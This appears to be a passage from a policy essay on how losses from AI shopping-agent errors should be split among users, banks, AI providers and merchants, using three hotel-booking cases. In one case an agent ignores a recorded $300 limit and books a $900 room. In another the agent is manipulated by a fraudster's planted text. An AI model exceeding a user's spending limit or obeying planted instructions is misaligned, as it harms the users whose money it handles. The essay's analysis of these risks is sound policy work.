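American Express's promise covers more than an ordinary chargeback because an eligible user can recover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the agent's error. The company may refuse a claim if the user's request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one on a busy street. The price is easy to verify, but American Express could argue that "quiet" is as subjective as "really nice."

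The $900 booking in version B should qualify because the price exceeds the recorded limit. Version A probably qualifies only if the record includes the word "refundable." The payment in version C also differs from what the user wanted, but it is unclear whether American Express would treat it as an agent's error or as ordinary fraud.

American Express can make this promise more easily than most banks because it often acts as issuer, network and acquirer at once. It can see both sides of a purchase and may receive shopping cart details. It also controls which agents can register, so it could exclude one that makes too many mistakes. The published terms do not specify whether American Express will absorb the losses or recover them from merchants or AI providers. They also allow it to change the protection at any time.

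### Proposals to change the rules

*Agentic Commerce is Coming* (Clemens, 2026), an article for the technology policy group Center for Data Innovation, asks the CFPB to update Regulation E to make clear that consumers who authorize an agent do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected. Clemens worries about agents that order the wrong item or quantity, or that buy a product mistakenly listed at an absurdly high price, an error a person would have spotted.

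Such a clarification would help most in version B, if the CFPB also decided that a payment above the user's limit was unauthorized. It would do little for version A, because Regulation E doesn't treat a poor choice of room as an error even when a person makes it. Banks would at first pay for any new refunds, unless the update gave them a claim against AI providers.

The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper lists a wider set of ideas from its symposium. Some would change who pays much more than others.

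| Option | What it could do about losses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market for now | Keeps the present division of losses | Users may have little recourse if serious harm comes before new rules |
| State licensing | Surety bonds could pay users | Licenses for money transmitters in 49 states can take two years and $1 million |
| Disputes modeled on credit reporting | Users could see the data behind a purchase and have it investigated | Slow and costly for a large number of small purchases |
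| A ban on kickbacks from merchants | Prevents some bad purchases | Does not cover honest mistakes |
| More action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Targets unfair or deceptive providers | The agency is small, and companies may learn what it objects to only from a case |
| Certification by a standards body | Payment networks could exclude uncertified agents | The industry may write standards that suit itself |
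| Better contract terms | Could give users rights that they can't waive | Nobody may be able to impose the terms without a law or an industry standard |
| Legislation | Could assign losses directly | Only a small minority of attendees supported it |

The association thinks immediate government action is unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private network rules that bind AI providers as well as banks and merchants. Card networks already use such rules to divide losses between banks, and access to the network gives a provider a strong reason to comply. Network rules could be in place sooner than a new law, but the companies that write them might leave consumers with a larger share of the losses than a legislature would.

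Consumer groups focus more on keeping existing protections. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center urged members of Congress to reject safe harbors, regulatory sandboxes and any override of state consumer protection laws. It argued that these would shift the cost of misconduct from companies to the people they hurt, and asked Congress to monitor how the law applies to AI agents. Consumer Reports has told Congress that it found barriers to refunds and unclear accountability when it reviewed banking apps and other digital payment services. Neither group's recommendations settle how banks and AI providers should divide a loss after the user is refunded.

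*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

### Who should pay for the three hotel mistakes

The aims of spreading losses, reducing them and keeping disputes cheap often favor different payers.

| Aim | A: $280, nonrefundable | B: $900 | C: fraudster |
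|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce losses | AI provider, with the hotel reselling the room | AI provider, or a company that skipped a required check of the limit | AI provider and the fraudster's acquirer |
| Spread losses | AI provider or bank | AI provider or bank | Banks or a shared fund |
| Keep disputes cheap | User, because no claim is necessary | Whoever let the payment exceed a recorded limit | User's bank |

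#### Version A

The aims conflict most sharply in version A. Leaving the loss with the user costs nothing to administer, but gives the provider little reason to correct its agent. Suppose each mistake costs $80 after the hotel resells the room, and each claim costs $15 to handle. Ignoring the cost of prevention, making the provider pay would save money overall if it led the provider to prevent about 16% of mistakes. That seems achievable for a provider that only has to check whether a room is refundable.

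The provider should therefore probably pay if the user asked for a refundable room and the hotel disclosed its terms. It should pay only if the user has to cancel, since someone who takes the trip as planned has lost little. If the approval screen prominently showed "nonrefundable," the user could fairly bear a small share of the loss.

#### Version B

All three aims support making someone other than the user pay in version B, provided there is a record of the $300 limit. A computer can compare the price with the limit, so a dispute should be short. If a company was supposed to enforce the limit and failed, it should pay. Otherwise the AI provider should, because its agent ignored the instruction.

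The right amount of compensation depends on what happens after the booking. If the hotel cancels in time and resells the room at full price, there may be almost nothing to pay. If the user stays in the $900 room, a refund of $600 is fairer than one of $900, because the user was willing to spend $300. A user who saw and approved the $900 price has a much weaker claim.

#### Version C

In version C, the fraudster should pay but probably can't be found. Several companies had a chance to prevent the loss. The AI provider could have made its agent harder to manipulate, the acquirer could have checked the merchant more carefully, and the issuer could have stopped the payment. *Fraud in Focus* (Sanchez-Adams, 2025), testimony for the National Consumer Law Center, also includes telecommunications and social media companies among those that can enable or prevent fraud.

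Working out which party could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost would cost more than the room. The user's bank should therefore refund the user first, then recover fixed shares from the AI provider and the acquirer. Britain already splits refunds for scam victims this way between the sending and receiving payment firms.

Splitting losses in fixed shares weakens each party's incentive to prevent them. A provider that bears half of an expected $1 loss won't spend 60 cents to prevent it, even though doing so would save money overall. Regulators could address this by fining providers that omit basic defenses against planted text, whether or not anyone loses money.

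None of this works for someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer, because there is no AI provider to pay. That user chose the software, configured it and decided which checks to run, so the case for leaving them with the loss in versions A and B is much stronger. In version C, the user's bank should still refund them and recover part of the money from the acquirer, because the user has less control over a fraudster's tricks and the acquirer had the same chance to stop the fraudster as with any other agent.
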